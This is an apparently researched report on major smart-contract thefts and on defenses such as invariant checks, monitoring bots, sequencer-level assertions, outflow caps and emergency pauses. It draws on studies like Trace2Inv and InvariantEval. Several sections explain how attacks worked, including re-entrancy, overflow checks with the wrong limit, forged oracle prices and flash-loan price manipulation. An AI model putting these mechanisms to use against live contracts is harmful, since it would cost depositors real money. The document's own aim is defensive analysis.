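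### Four checks that did not hold

Balancer's pools had no rule against what happened. The next four victims did have one.

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. On 17 June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million of its ether, then worth between 50 and 60 million dollars. The contract checked that investors withdrew no more than they owned, but it sent the money before lowering the recorded balance. On Ethereum, sending ether to a contract also runs that contract's code, which can call the sender again before the first call has finished (re-entrancy). Each time the attacker's contract did this, the fund's records still showed the old balance, so the check passed.

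The three-account ledger is also out of balance halfway through a payment, which is harmless if nobody can act on it until the payment ends. The DAO's code let outsiders act before a payment had finished. A security firm had reviewed the code, and five days before the theft one of the fund's developers publicly assured investors that a newly discovered bug of this kind put no money at risk. Most of Ethereum's users later agreed to change the blockchain's records so that investors could get their ether back. Those who objected continued the unaltered blockchain as Ethereum Classic.

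Contracts now commonly guard against re-entrancy with a lock that a function sets when it starts and releases when it ends. This lock can fail in ways that nobody reading the source code would notice. On 30 July 2023, attackers drained three pools of the exchange Curve that had such a lock. They exploited a bug in the compiler, the program that translates source code into the instructions Ethereum executes. The compiler had given separate locks to functions that should have shared one, so a lock on one function did not keep callers out of another. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) puts the loss at about 37 million dollars. The pools' code had gone live less than three days after the release of the first faulty compiler version. The paper proves, directly from the compiled instructions, that the lock holds in a later version of the pool built after the fix.

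Nomad was a bridge, a service that locks tokens on one blockchain and releases equivalent tokens on another. It lost about 190 million dollars on 1 August 2022. A bridge must pay out only for messages that really came from the other blockchain. Nomad's contract looked up the proof recorded for each message and checked that it was on a list of accepted proofs. In June 2022, a routine update put the value zero on that list. Ethereum also returns zero for a record that nobody has written, so the contract began accepting every message without a proof. Hundreds of people withdrew tokens, because they only had to copy an earlier withdrawal and put in their own address.

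The firm Quantstamp had audited Nomad's code only a few months earlier. The check was sensible, and starting a value at zero is common practice. They were unsafe only when combined, and a setting combined them. A test that sent one unproved message to the updated contract would have found the problem.

Euler, a lending service, lost about 197 million dollars on 13 March 2023. Its central rule required a borrower's collateral to exceed their debt by some margin, and Euler checked this after operations that could weaken an account. In 2022 it added a function that let users donate part of their deposits to its reserves, but left out this check, presumably because giving money away seems harmless to everyone else. But deposits also serve as collateral. The attacker donated enough collateral to make one of their own accounts insolvent, then profited from the discount Euler offered to anyone who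 took over bad debts. Sherlock, a firm that audits and insures protocols, had reviewed the function and later acknowledged missing the flaw. Over the three weeks after the attack, the attacker returned almost all of the money that was still recoverable.

Euler's rule was correct and worked wherever Euler applied it. But Euler's developers had to add the check to each function separately, so they could forget it whenever they wrote a new one.

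Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost about 223 million dollars on 22 May 2025 because the check itself was faulty. Numbers in a smart contract have a maximum size, and a result that exceeds it can lose its leading digits. On a counter with four digits, 100 × 100 gives 0000 instead of 10,000. A correct check would block multiplying any number above 99 by 100. If a programmer set the limit at 999 by mistake, 100 would pass and the result would be zero. Cetus used a check with this kind of error when it calculated how much people had to pay for a share in a pool. The attacker got an enormous share for practically nothing and exchanged it for the pool's real tokens.

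The mistake was in a shared mathematics library, and several audits had missed it. The code had an overflow check, so an auditor who only asked whether one existed would have found no problem.

About 60 million dollars of the stolen money reached Ethereum. The remaining 162 million or so stayed on Sui because its validators began to ignore every transaction from the thief's addresses. A week later, the validators and the holders of Sui's currency voted to change the blockchain's software so that it could move the frozen funds without the thief's signature. This recovered most of the money, but also showed that a large enough majority on Sui can freeze and reassign anyone's assets.

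### A forged price and a valid signature

A contract can apply a sound rule to false information. *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, White's entry of 3 December 2026 in her log of cryptocurrency failures, describes how an attacker forged an update from the price oracle of Hydration, a DeFi blockchain. The update made a small amount of collateral appear to be worth billions of dollars, and the attacker borrowed against it. The rule that Euler failed to apply would not have helped, because the collateral easily covered the loan at the forged price.

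A larger theft of this type hit the trading platform Ostium in July 2026. The attacker broke into the off-chain systems that supplied its prices, passed off false price reports as valid, and made 23.75 million dollars in artificial profits by opening and closing large positions. The money came from the vault that held liquidity providers' funds, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). A contract could reject prices that jump too far at once, but real prices sometimes jump too, and the limit would then block legitimate trades just when traders most need to act.

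Basic accounting failures also still happen. On the same day as the Hydration theft, White recorded one on ApeChain, where a bug let an attacker double their balance 28 times in one transaction, from 1 token to 268 million. The attacker moved tokens worth almost 10 million dollars to Ethereum. The first doubling would have violated a rule that transfers must not change the total number of tokens.

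Chainflip, by contrast, lost money without any wrong balance or false price. It is a service for swapping assets between blockchains, and it keeps customers' bitcoin and ether in vaults that pay out only with a valid signature. White explains that the signing key is divided among 150 validators, that 100 of them must cooperate to sign, and that they replace the key every three days. On 21 November 2026, an attacker used valid signatures to take about 12.6 million dollars, almost everything in the Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

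Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a provisional explanation. The attacker registered as a new validator, which was enough to connect to the other validators' computers. A flaw in a third-party networking library then let the attacker run programs on those computers and copy their parts of the key. With enough parts, the attacker could sign payments that Chainflip had never requested.

Every payment had the right signature, so the vaults' rule held throughout. The property that failed was that validators sign only what Chainflip has requested, and the vaults could not check it. Ferrando's condition for an exact monitor applies here. A requested payment and a stolen one can't be told apart from the signature alone, so a monitor also needs Chainflip's list of requests.

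Chainflip had a monitor on the vaults, and it posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft of bitcoin. But the company was still evaluating the monitor and, because of earlier false alarms, had not yet connected it to the system that calls staff. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after that warning, taking about $4 million in dollar-pegged tokens and 520 ether. Another half hour passed before a team member raised the alarm. Replacing the key took about twelve minutes once someone had proposed it, so a prompt response to the first warning might well have saved the Ethereum vault.

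### Five ways for a rule to fail

*Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) sorts 276 real attacks and 91 audit findings by where the mistaken assumption lies. Its four groups are trust in a price source, a protocol's internal accounting, the state of its trading pools, and missing protection at the moment of execution. One of the audit findings concerns Caviar, an exchange whose pools accepted the full amount of two tokens but issued shares only for the smaller contribution. Anyone who deposited the tokens in the wrong proportion lost the excess to the other shareholders.

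The table below sorts the cases by what was wrong with the rule, because that determines what could have helped. If a rule is absent, someone has to think of it. If a rule is missing from one function, a tool that tries every function may find the gap. If the data are false, the developers have to look outside the contract. Some cases fit more than one row. The DAO's check, for instance, read an outdated balance, which is also a kind of false data. Balancer appears twice because the properties that Certora had proved remained true while the protocol was losing money.

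| How the rule failed | Case and approximate loss | What should have held | Why it did not protect the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Balancer, November 2025, 121 million dollars | No trade lowers the value of a share | The pools calculated prices from *D* but never checked whether a trade had lowered it |
| Wrong | Nomad, August 2022, 190 million dollars | The bridge pays out only for proved messages | An update made the value for "no proof recorded" an accepted one |
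| Wrong | Cetus, May 2025, 223 million dollars | No calculation exceeds the maximum size of a number | The overflow check used the wrong limit |
| Not applied on every path | The DAO, June 2016, 50 to 60 million dollars | Nobody withdraws more than they own | Calls made during a payment met a balance that the contract had not yet lowered |
| Not applied on every path | Euler, March 2023, 197 million dollars | Collateral covers debt | The function for donations did not include the check |
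| Fed false data | Hydration, December 2026, 2.2 million dollars | Collateral covers debt | A forged price made a small deposit look like billions |
| Satisfied during the theft | Chainflip, November 2026, 12.6 million dollars | Vaults pay only with a valid signature | The thief had enough parts of the key to produce one |
| Satisfied during the theft | Balancer, as above | Nobody creates shares without adding assets | The property did not cover the price of a trade |

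## How can a violated invariant stop a transaction on a live blockchain?

Suppose a savings contract, or vault, holds 1,000 units and owes its depositors 1,000. Its invariant is that it always holds at least as much as it owes. A bug lets a thief who owns nothing in the vault withdraw 900 units in a single transaction, leaving 100 units against debts of 1,000. A check on this invariant can run inside the contract, in a program that watches the blockchain, or in the software that builds new blocks. Developers can also simply cap how much leaves the vault per day. If everything works as designed, the results are:

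| Where the check runs | What the thief gets | Whom else it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the contract | Nothing | Nobody |
| In an outside monitor that can pause the vault | 900 units | Every user, once the pause takes effect |
| In block production | Nothing | Nobody |
| In a limit of 100 units a day | 100 units on the first day | Anyone who tries to withdraw after the thief |

### Inside the contract

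At the end of every withdrawal, the contract compares what it holds with what it owes. If a theft would leave it holding 100 while owing 1,000, the contract reverts the transaction without human intervention. This undoes the withdrawal, but the attacker still pays the transaction fee.

Checking an invariant with a simple comparison adds little to the gas that users pay. In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (2024), Chen and colleagues replayed past transactions against contracts with added checks, and gas use rose by at most 0.68 per cent. *ContractGuard* (2019), a more ambitious monitor that looks for unusual paths through a contract's code, added 26 per cent on average and 86 per cent in the worst case. OpenZeppelin reports that projects often leave out protective mechanisms to save a few wei per transaction, but that saving seems too small to justify leaving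 out simple checks.

Some invariants are too expensive to check directly. A vault with 10,000 depositors can't add up all their balances at each withdrawal, so developers have the contract keep a running total, and the check is reliable only if that total is accurate.

The bigger difficulty is that developers must include the check before launch, unless they make the contract upgradeable. An upgradeable contract usually has a fixed part, called a proxy, which holds the money and forwards each call to code at another address. An administrator can point the proxy to new code that includes the missing check. But anyone who steals the administrator's key can point it to code that gives the money away, and honest updates can also go wrong, as Nomad's did.

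### An alert and a pause

Forta's bots monitor the blockchain from outside, and each looks for something specific, such as an unusually large transaction, according to Forta's *Network Overview*. Computers called scan nodes feed the bots new blockchain data and publish their alerts, which subscribers receive by email or chat message. A script, or someone with the right key, then sends a transaction that pauses the vault.

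In the example, the bot detects the withdrawal after it has happened. The pause can take effect in the next block at the earliest, and by then 900 units are gone. All-or-nothing execution makes checks inside a contract effective, but here it helps the thief, because no pause can come between the first and last steps of a transaction.

A pause helps more when a theft takes several transactions. *SoK* (2021), a survey of DeFi, describes an attacker who used the same single-transaction attack on the protocol Harvest 32 times and took 33.8 million dollars, or about 1 million each time. A pause after the third attack would have saved most of the money.

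The other opportunity comes before the theft, because attackers often put a helper contract on the blockchain some time before they use it. *SoK* (2022), a study of attacks between 2018 and 2022, found such a delay in 56 per cent of cases. The delay averaged about an hour for attacks on flaws in a protocol's design. Attackers can eliminate this delay by creating and using the helper in the same transaction.

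Few victims reacted in time. Of the 183 in the 2022 study, 87 had a pause function, 51 used it within 48 hours, and one used it within the first hour. A pause usually needs signatures from several people, often in different time zones. Forta's *The Future of Threat Prevention in Web3* (2023) reports that the company asked more than a dozen teams what they would do with five minutes' warning, and all of them said they couldn't act that fast.

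*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 52 emergency interventions. The median time to contain an incident was about 30 minutes when a fixed group of keyholders could act, and 60 to 90 minutes when a council had to decide. Votes by a whole community took days or weeks. The two studies don't show that reactions have become faster, even though the more recent figures look better, because the newer study measures time from the first alert instead of the theft and includes only cases in which someone intervened.

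A script can pause a contract without waiting for a person to act. Forta's *Preventing Smart Contract Exploits with Automatic Pausing* (2024) includes one that does this when Forta's Attack Detector raises an alert. To stop a theft that takes only one transaction, the script has to act on signs of preparation, which are ambiguous. The Attack Detector therefore combines alerts about the same address from several stages of an attack, such as obtaining funds and creating a contract. Forta's *Attack Detector Bot* acknowledges that the detector misses some attacks as a result. Forta claims that false alarms would have paused fewer than 1 per cent of protocols.

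Independent researchers got less impressive results from a related method. In *Beyond the Public Mempool*, Parhizkari, Iannillo and colleagues trained a model to recognise attack contracts as they appear on Ethereum. It detected 79 per cent of them and wrongly flagged just under 1.8 per cent of harmless contracts, or almost 180 in every 10,000. That is far too many false alarms for an automatic pause.

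Defenders had another way to stop a theft, because transactions normally wait in a public queue, the mempool, before they enter a block. A defender could spot the theft there, copy it and pay a higher fee, so that the copy ran first and moved the money somewhere safe. Attackers can avoid this by sending transactions privately to the people who build blocks. *Demystifying Private Transactions and Their Impact in PoW and PoS Ethereum* (2025) found private transactions in 11 per cent of attacks before Ethereum changed how it agrees on blocks in 2022, and in 41 per cent afterwards. *BACKRUNNER* (2024), which examined 54 attacks, found that even when a theft is public, rival bots bid up the fees enough to reduce the amount rescued.

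### A check in block production

Linea is a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. It runs transactions on its own network and sends Ethereum the results with a proof of their correctness. A program called the sequencer decides which transactions enter Linea's blocks. In January 2026, Linea connected the sequencer to the Credible Layer, a system from the company Phylax. Linea's *Write and deploy assertions* describes how it works:

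1. A developer writes an invariant as a separate program, called an assertion, and registers it for a contract. It takes effect after a waiting period.
2. When a user sends a transaction, the sequencer passes it to a checker that runs alongside.
3. The checker simulates the transaction and runs the relevant assertions on the result.
4. If they all pass, the transaction goes into a block. If any of them fails, the sequencer drops the transaction.

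The simulated bad withdrawal leaves the vault with 100 units and debts of 1,000, so the sequencer drops the transaction. No defensive transaction has to be processed before the thief's, and the thief can't avoid the check by sending the transaction privately, because it still has to pass the sequencer. Assertions can also protect contracts that can no longer be changed, and do calculations that would cost too much gas inside a contract. *Credible Blocks* describes an early Phylax benchmark in which checking 1,900 transactions against 900 assertions added about 50 milliseconds to the time needed to build a block.

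Euler was one of the first users. According to Elem and Talmon, one of Euler's invariants is that a healthy account cannot become open to liquidation (a forced sale of its collateral) within a single transaction. Euler's donation function lacked a check of this kind in 2023. An assertion can check the outcome of the whole transaction, so Euler doesn't have to repeat the check in every function. Still, developers choose what triggers an assertion, and can choose too narrowly. Linea's sample assertion forbids a change in a contract's owner but runs only when someone calls the usual function for transferring ownership, so it would miss a change made through any other function.

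Linea's claim that the system adds no new trust assumptions is too strong. Linea argues that anyone who trusts the network to include transactions can trust it to enforce assertions. But users soon notice when a network ignores their transactions, while they may not notice that it has stopped enforcing an assertion until a theft goes through. Elem and Talmon, who otherwise praise the system, say the sequencer's operator controls enforcement.

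The proofs that Linea sends to Ethereum don't solve this problem. Linea's *Trust model* explains that they prevent anyone from forging the blockchain's state. They don't rule out theft through a bug, because the faulty contract still runs as written. Phylax's original design handled the problem better, because whoever built the blocks would face a financial penalty for letting a violation through, and anyone could submit the evidence.

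In Linea's defence, its users already depend heavily on the operator. L2BEAT, which tracks the risks of such networks, says that withdrawals freeze if the operator fails, and that others can take over only after six months without finalised blocks.

Users also have to trust whoever writes the assertions. *Protocol-Level Smart Contract Invariant Protection via Pre-Mempool Validation*, which proposes a similar system for Ethereum, concedes that a malicious administrator could use the rules to censor users or disable a contract, but argues that administrators of upgradeable contracts already have that power. Linea says that all active assertions are public, and the waiting period gives users some time to object or leave.

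Forta now also sells screening before transactions reach the sequencer, but without declared invariants. Its AI model gives each simulated transaction a risk score from 0 to 1, and each customer chooses the score above which to block. This could stop a theft that no developer anticipated, but someone whose payment is blocked has no written rule to dispute. Forta's *Why Transaction Screening?* claims that the model detects over 99 per cent of exploits and wrongly flags one transaction in 500,000. Forta answers the charge of censorship by saying that it delays flagged transactions rather than blocking them permanently.

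### A limit on outflow

An outflow limit doesn't distinguish theft from ordinary withdrawals. It requires only that, over some period such as the last 24 hours,

withdrawals − deposits ≤ cap.

Parity, which develops software for the Polkadot blockchain, describes a limit like this for a bridge to Ethereum. Subtracting deposits keeps traders who move money back and forth from using up the allowance. Parity chose 24 hours because that is roughly how long a security council needs to notice and respond.

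With a cap of 100 units, the withdrawal of 900 fails. The thief can still take 100 units immediately and another 100 after each 24 hours. If the team takes *T* hours to stop the theft, the most the vault can lose is

100 × (⌊*T*/24⌋ + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding down. A response after 10 hours limits the loss to 100 units, and one after 30 hours to 200. The keyholders who were hopelessly slow against a single transaction now have most of a day.

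*EIP-5075* proposed building such limits into Ethereum contracts. ERC-7265, a later proposal for a "circuit breaker", lets developers choose what happens at the threshold. The contract can revert further withdrawals, or hold the tokens and release them after a delay. The delay is gentler on honest users, who eventually get their money, and it gives the team time to investigate a suspicious withdrawal. Meir Bank, one of the proposers, said in The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* that by the time a team understands an attack, it is usually too late.

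Phylax offers a ready-made assertion, *ERC4626CumulativeOutflowAssertion*, that works from outside a running vault to cap its outflow. Chainlink, whose network moves tokens between blockchains, limits transfers with allowances that refill over time. Its *Rate Limit Management Overview* warns operators that changes to a limit take effect immediately and directly affect users' transfers.

The cap is hard to choose because a high one lets a thief take more, but a low one blocks honest withdrawals on busy days, especially during a panic, when everyone wants to withdraw at once.

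### What stopping costs

Forta itself compares pausing a contract to a bank stopping all payments because of one fraudulent cheque. Other contracts that depend on the paused one may stop working too. OpenZeppelin replies that the pause protects them, because their transactions with the protocol under attack fail instead of spreading the damage.

Pausing a lending service can also cause losses for its lenders. Suppose a borrower owes 80 units against collateral worth 100, and the service normally sells the collateral if its value falls to 90. If a pause blocks the sale and the value falls to 70, the lenders are 10 units short. The pause may also have prevented the borrower from repaying.

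Builders have responded with narrower pauses. The lending service Aave can pause a single market instead of the whole protocol. *Axient* (2026), a design for trading with borrowed money, pauses operations that increase risk but still allows those that reduce it. In lending, this would keep repayments open. It would do less for depositors, because a pause that stops a thief from withdrawing also stops them. In Elem and Talmon's sample, measures aimed at particular accounts or features contained 43.5 per cent of the damage on average, against 40.4 per cent for measures that affected a whole protocol or blockchain. The difference is small, but it gives no reason to think that narrower measures protect less.

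The power to pause is a risk in itself, since its holders can misuse it or lose their keys. Elem and Talmon put the trade-off in a formula. For an emergency power *m* and possible incidents *h*,

expected cost(*m*) = cost of having the power(*m*) + Σₕ Pr(*h*) × [time to contain(*m*) × damage rate(*h*) + disruption(*m*)].

The first term applies even if nobody ever uses the power. They admit that these quantities are hard to measure, but the formula shows when a faster response justifies the risk of giving a group this power. If a thief drains 1 million dollars a minute, keyholders who act 40 minutes sooner than a council save 40 million dollars. If the theft is over after one transaction, they save nothing, and users have accepted the risk of a powerful group for no benefit in that case.

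One response is to limit emergency powers. The exchange Curve has an emergency group that can stop the issue of new tokens but can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. StakeWise used its emergency powers to recover tokens after the Balancer theft, and its team then started a vote to give them up. These powers can also expire, as Balancer's had for most of the robbed pools. Elem and Talmon therefore recommend tying expiry to evidence of safety, such as formal verification or a long bounty period without critical findings.

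Finally, Forta warns that if the conditions for an automatic pause are public, attackers, or competitors who want to shut a service down, can trigger one on purpose. MakerDAO, which issues a dollar-pegged token, abandoned its emergency shutdown partly because of the risk of malicious triggering, according to Elem and Talmon. An outflow limit has a similar weakness, because a large depositor can use up the allowance by withdrawing their own money. OpenZeppelin recommends automation only when false alarms are close to zero. Forta suggests a temporary pause, such as one hour, while the keyholders decide what to do. That limits the harm from one false trigger, but an attacker who can cause one can probably cause another an hour later.

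## How many past exploits would invariants have stopped?

Two studies have tested invariants against real thefts on Ethereum. Chen and colleagues built Trace2Inv, a tool that learns limits from a contract's past transactions, and its best combination of limits would have blocked 23 of 27 exploits. Bobadilla and colleagues wrote invariants by hand for 28 exploits, and every one stopped the attack. However, they wrote these invariants after the thefts and failed to find one for 25 other attacks. Some of their invariants would also have blocked most of a contract's ordinary transactions.

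### An attack unlike anything in the contract's history

Harvest Finance, which lost 33.8 million dollars to a repeated single-transaction attack in October 2020, invested its customers' dollar-pegged tokens. Customers who deposited the token USDC received shares, and Harvest used USDC's price on the exchange Curve to work out how many. Each round of the attack went like this:

1. The attacker borrowed a large sum and bought USDC on Curve, which raised the price there.
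2. They deposited 49.98 million USDC and received 51.46 million shares, too many because of the inflated price.
3. They sold the USDC they had bought on Curve, and the price fell back.
4. They redeemed the shares for 50.30 million USDC.

This gained the attacker 0.32 million USDC, before subtracting the cost of moving the price, and the attacker did it three times in each transaction. The attacker funded this with a flash loan, which requires no upfront capital because the borrower repays it within the same transaction.

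The attack was the first withdrawal by another contract instead of a user's own account. It also used more gas and withdrew more USDC than any earlier transaction, and it pushed the number of shares to a record 179 million. A rule that only user accounts may withdraw would have blocked it. A cap of 160 million shares would have reduced the profit below the cost of moving the price. Neither rule would have affected any earlier customer.

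### Learning the limits automatically

Trace2Inv has 23 rule templates. In "no withdrawal may exceed ___ tokens", it fills in the largest withdrawal so far. It keeps a rule without a number, such as "only user accounts may call this function", if no past transaction broke it. For a rule that lists who may call a function, it fills in the past callers and drops the rule if there are more than five.

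The templates come from research papers and from 2,181 checks in projects audited by the firm ConsenSys. Only 38 per cent of those checks fitted a general template, while half were specific to one protocol, so a tool like this can't produce them. *Raven* (2025) groups real transactions by the check that cancelled them, and identifies six kinds of check missing from earlier catalogues of general rules. These accounted for about 30 per cent of the cancelled transactions in its test set.

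Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 42 contracts involved in 27 exploits between February 2020 and August 2022. Each exploit cost at least 300,000 dollars. The tool derived its limits from the first 70 per cent of each contract's transactions, and the researchers tested them on the rest. They also worked out by hand whether an attacker who knew about a rule could have changed the attack and still made a similar profit.

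| Rule | Exploits blocked, of 27 | False blocks, per cent | Blocked exploits that an informed attacker could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on the gas available when a call starts | 18 | 2.4 | 17 |
| A limit on values that affect a payment | 18 | 1.6 | 6 |
| A limit on each withdrawal | 17 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Only user accounts may call | 15 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A limit on the gas a call uses | 15 | 2.6 | 0 |
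| No deposit and withdrawal by the same user in one block | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| **Combination A:** user accounts only, a limit on gas used, and a limit on values | 23 | 3.99 | 3 |
| **Combination B:** user accounts only, and at least one of the one-block rule and the limit on values | 20 | 0.28 | 2 |

The paper's summary mentions 23 blocked exploits and a false-block rate as low as 0.28 per cent together, but no single combination of invariants achieved both. Combination A blocks about one legitimate transaction in 25, while combination B blocks about one in 360 but stops three fewer exploits.

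The limit on starting gas shows why the last column matters. It blocked as many exploits as any other single rule, but an attacker can bypass it by passing less gas to the call. Attackers can read a contract's rules on the blockchain, so this limit would protect almost nobody for long.

A limit on withdrawals holds up better. A customer can still withdraw more than the limit in several steps, which would have worked for all ten false blocks that the researchers sampled. Attackers often can't, because many attacks are profitable only if a large sum moves at once. Seventeen of the 27 exploits also used flash loans, which must be repaid within a single transaction, so any rule that forces the attacker to use several transactions takes away that funding.

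### Why 23 of 27 is optimistic

Chen and colleagues chose the two combinations by trying many on the same 27 exploits, so the scores would probably be lower on new exploits. The Harvest attack, which is in the test set, also inspired the two gas rules.

A more serious problem is that Ethereum has since started to let user accounts run contract code. The rule that only user accounts may call a contract worked because those accounts could not run code of their own, which complicated attacks need. The researchers had warned in a footnote that a planned upgrade would make the rule completely bypassable. Both combinations include this rule, and it stopped two exploits that the other four of the five strongest rules missed. Combination B probably depends on it more, because its other half generally blocks a transaction only if the transaction breaks two rules at once.

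Two apparent false blocks turned out to be unreported thefts from Rari Capital and Yearn, so the actual false-block rate may be slightly lower than the measured one.

Trace2Inv also can't learn anything about a contract that has no history. *Enforcing Control Flow Integrity on DeFi Smart Contracts* (Chen, Minwalla and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with CrossGuard, which developers configure once, at launch. CrossGuard allows simple, independent calls to a protocol and blocks unusual sequences, such as re-entrant calls. It would have blocked 35 of 37 past attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.26 per cent.

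Rules about the sequence of calls can't stop a theft that takes a single ordinary call. In September 2024, the protocol Bedrock DeFi mistakenly sold a bitcoin-backed token at one token per ether, although bitcoin was worth far more, so anyone could profit by buying. Preventing this takes a rule about the price, such as the one Bobadilla and colleagues wrote, which requires that a buyer receive fewer tokens than the ether they pay.

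### Writing the invariant after the theft

The InvariantEval benchmark draws on DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of programs that reproduce real attacks. For each selected attack, two researchers independently wrote an invariant, with a limit of eight hours per case. They could use the contract's code, published analyses of the theft and the program that reproduced it. A third researcher settled disagreements.

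BeautyChain (BEC), a token that an attacker exploited in April 2018, is a simple case. One function sent the same amount to several recipients. It multiplied the amount by the number of recipients and checked that the sender had that many tokens. But the contract's numbers went no higher than 2²⁵⁶ − 1, and nothing guarded the multiplication against overflow, the error behind the Cetus theft. The attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2²⁵⁵, so the contract calculated

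2 × 2²⁵⁵ = 2²⁵⁶ → 0.

It checked that the sender had at least zero tokens, then credited each recipient with 2²⁵⁵. The added invariant is

amount ≤ (2²⁵⁶ − 1) / number of recipients.

With two recipients the limit is just below 2²⁵⁵, so the attack reverts.

The 28 invariants fall into eight families:

| Family | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and oracles | 8 | Bedrock DeFi: a buyer receives fewer tokens than the ether they pay |
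| Ledger, supply and conservation | 6 | Uerii: new tokens never take the supply above a cap |
| Access control | 4 | APEMAGA: only an account's owner may call the function that destroys its tokens |
| Calls to other contracts | 4 | JAY: a lock prevents re-entrancy |
| Business logic | 2 | JokInTheBox: nobody withdraws the same deposit twice |
| Arithmetic | 2 | BEC: the multiplication never exceeds the maximum number |
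| Input checks | 1 | VINU: an address supplied by the caller is not a contract |
| Initial settings | 1 | Uwerx: someone has set the address of the trading pool |

Each of the six ledger checks tests a single operation, for example that a payment equals the amount due. None of them adds up everyone's balances the way the rule for Ann, Ben and Cara does. Even if these checks count as conservation rules, the other 22 of the 28 thefts needed a different kind of rule, so conservation alone would not have protected most of these contracts.

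To test an invariant, the researchers replayed real transactions:

1. They recreated the blockchain as it stood just before the transaction, including the effects of earlier transactions in the same block.
2. They ran the transaction on the original contract, which they had recompiled from its source code. If the result differed from what had really happened, they counted the replay as inconclusive.
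3. They ran it again on the contract with the added invariant. Any difference from step 2 must then come from the invariant.

They compared whether the transaction succeeded, which of its internal calls succeeded, and what data it changed. In all 28 cases, the invariant stopped both the original attack and the program that reproduced it.

### 28 out of 28, or 28 out of 53?

The perfect score follows from the method, as Bobadilla and colleagues acknowledge, because an invariant had to block its attack to enter the benchmark. For another 25 attacks they could not write a working invariant, which they put down to the time limit and to their limited knowledge of the protocols. Counting those attempts, the success rate is

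28 / (28 + 25) = 53 per cent.

The rate also doesn't cover all thefts on Ethereum. DeFiHackLabs lists 359 Ethereum attacks, and the researchers do not explain why they left out 306 of them. About 97 per cent of the 1.07 billion dollars in losses they report comes from BEC and SmartMesh, two tokens with the same kind of overflow bug.

Finding the right invariant is much easier in hindsight. The researchers knew which function the attacker had used and how it failed, while a developer before launch has to guess which of many functions will fail, and how. Certora, too, was working after the theft when it named the two properties that might have saved Balancer. The benchmark shows that the missing check is often very short, sometimes a single line. This is good evidence that invariants can stop attacks of these kinds, but we can't infer much from it about how often developers would think of the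 right one in time.

Trace2Inv is a fairer test in this respect because it derived each limit from transactions before the theft, although people chose its templates with past attacks in mind.

### How much legitimate business the invariants blocked

An invariant that blocks everything would also stop every attack, so the researchers replayed 108,637 earlier transactions too. They found that 98.3 per cent had the same effect with the invariant as without it. This average depends almost entirely on two busy tokens, BEC and grok, which supplied 92.8 per cent of the replays:

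| Contracts | Replayed | Changed by the invariant | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEC | 43,952 | 0 | 0 per cent |
| grok | 56,847 | 4 | 0.007 per cent |
| All others | 108,637 − 100,799 = 7,838 | 1,526 − 4 = 1,522 | 19.4 per cent |
| Total | 108,637 | 1,526 | 1.4 per cent |

Six of the 28 contracts had no earlier transactions to replay, so nobody knows what their invariants would have cost users.

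The 19.4 per cent overstates the false-block rate, because some of these transactions should have been blocked. The researchers classified 965 of the 1,522, or about 12 per cent of the 7,838, as running into an invariant that was too strict. The other 557 were attacks, misuse or a rescue. At APEMAGA, for example, 10 of the 11 earlier calls exploited the same flaw as the later, documented theft.

Misuse is a debatable category. It includes 466 transactions at the exchange Nimbus, where faulty code let ordinary traders make swaps that broke the intended pricing formula. The invariant enforced the formula correctly, but those traders would have considered the block false.

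The figure of 12 per cent also depends heavily on one contract, since the token QTN accounts for 782 of the 965 cases. It is more informative to look at each contract separately. Of the 22 with a history, 12 showed no change at all. In three others, the invariant would have blocked most of the normal traffic:

- At Yearn, which invests customers' deposits, the invariant let only the protocol's governance account call a function that puts the money to work. But a bot had been calling this function on a schedule, as it was supposed to. The invariant blocked 88 of 93 earlier calls, all of them from the bot.
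- At the lending service Inverse Finance, the invariant required an oracle's price to stay within 10 per cent of a reference value from Curve. Ordinary price swings had often exceeded that, and the invariant changed the outcome of 41 of 49 earlier calls.
- At QTN, an invariant on token transfers changed 782 of 1,406 transactions.

The Yearn mistake is easy to fix by adding the bot to the list of permitted callers, and a replay would have exposed the mistake before anyone turned the rule on. The Inverse Finance mistake is harder to fix. A wider band would let the legitimate calls through and, according to the researchers, still stop the huge price jump in the real attack, but it would also allow smaller manipulations.

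The invariant for the Anyswap bridge would have blocked a rescue. After the first theft, a friendly hacker used the same flaw to take money out of the remaining pools before a second attacker could get it. The contract could not distinguish this from a theft, because the two differed only in what the person meant to do with the money. An invariant in place from the start would have made the rescue unnecessary, so the conflict arises only if someone adds the invariant during a rescue.

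### Can software find the invariants?

InvCon, one of the first automatic invariant-finding tools for smart contracts, fills its templates with every suitable combination of a contract's variables and discards any candidate that a past transaction contradicts. Many of the remaining candidates are coincidences. If nobody in the three-account ledger has ever paid more than 15 units, InvCon would keep "no payment exceeds 15" as well as "the balances sum to 100".

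*Automated Invariant Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2024) describes InvCon+, a successor to InvCon that also tries to prove each remaining rule from the contract's code and keeps those it can prove. On 361 contracts for ordinary tokens, InvCon+ recovered 80 per cent of the rules such tokens should follow, compared with 19 per cent for InvCon.

Proof eliminates rules that held only by coincidence. But if a rule truly holds for the faulty code, no attack on that code can break it, so enforcing the rule achieves nothing. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that one of the tool's rules, that all balances sum to the total supply, would have stopped the BEC attack. This is presumably possible because the prover treats numbers as unlimited, so its proofs don't account for the overflow that happens on the real blockchain.

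Past misuse can also keep these tools from finding the right invariant. In one token's code, a programmer typed "not equal" instead of "equal", which let everyone except the intended account stop all transfers. Outsiders had used the function so often that InvCon+ could not infer who was supposed to control it.

InvCon+ did badly on the more complicated contracts in the Trace2Inv study, even though two of the researchers had worked on both tools. It blocked 3 of the 27 exploits, partly because it could process only 11 of the 42 contracts. It produced an average of 2,054 rules for each of those 11, and enforcing them all would have blocked 74 per cent of legitimate transactions. Someone would have to sort through the rules by hand, which would remove much of the benefit of generating them automatically.

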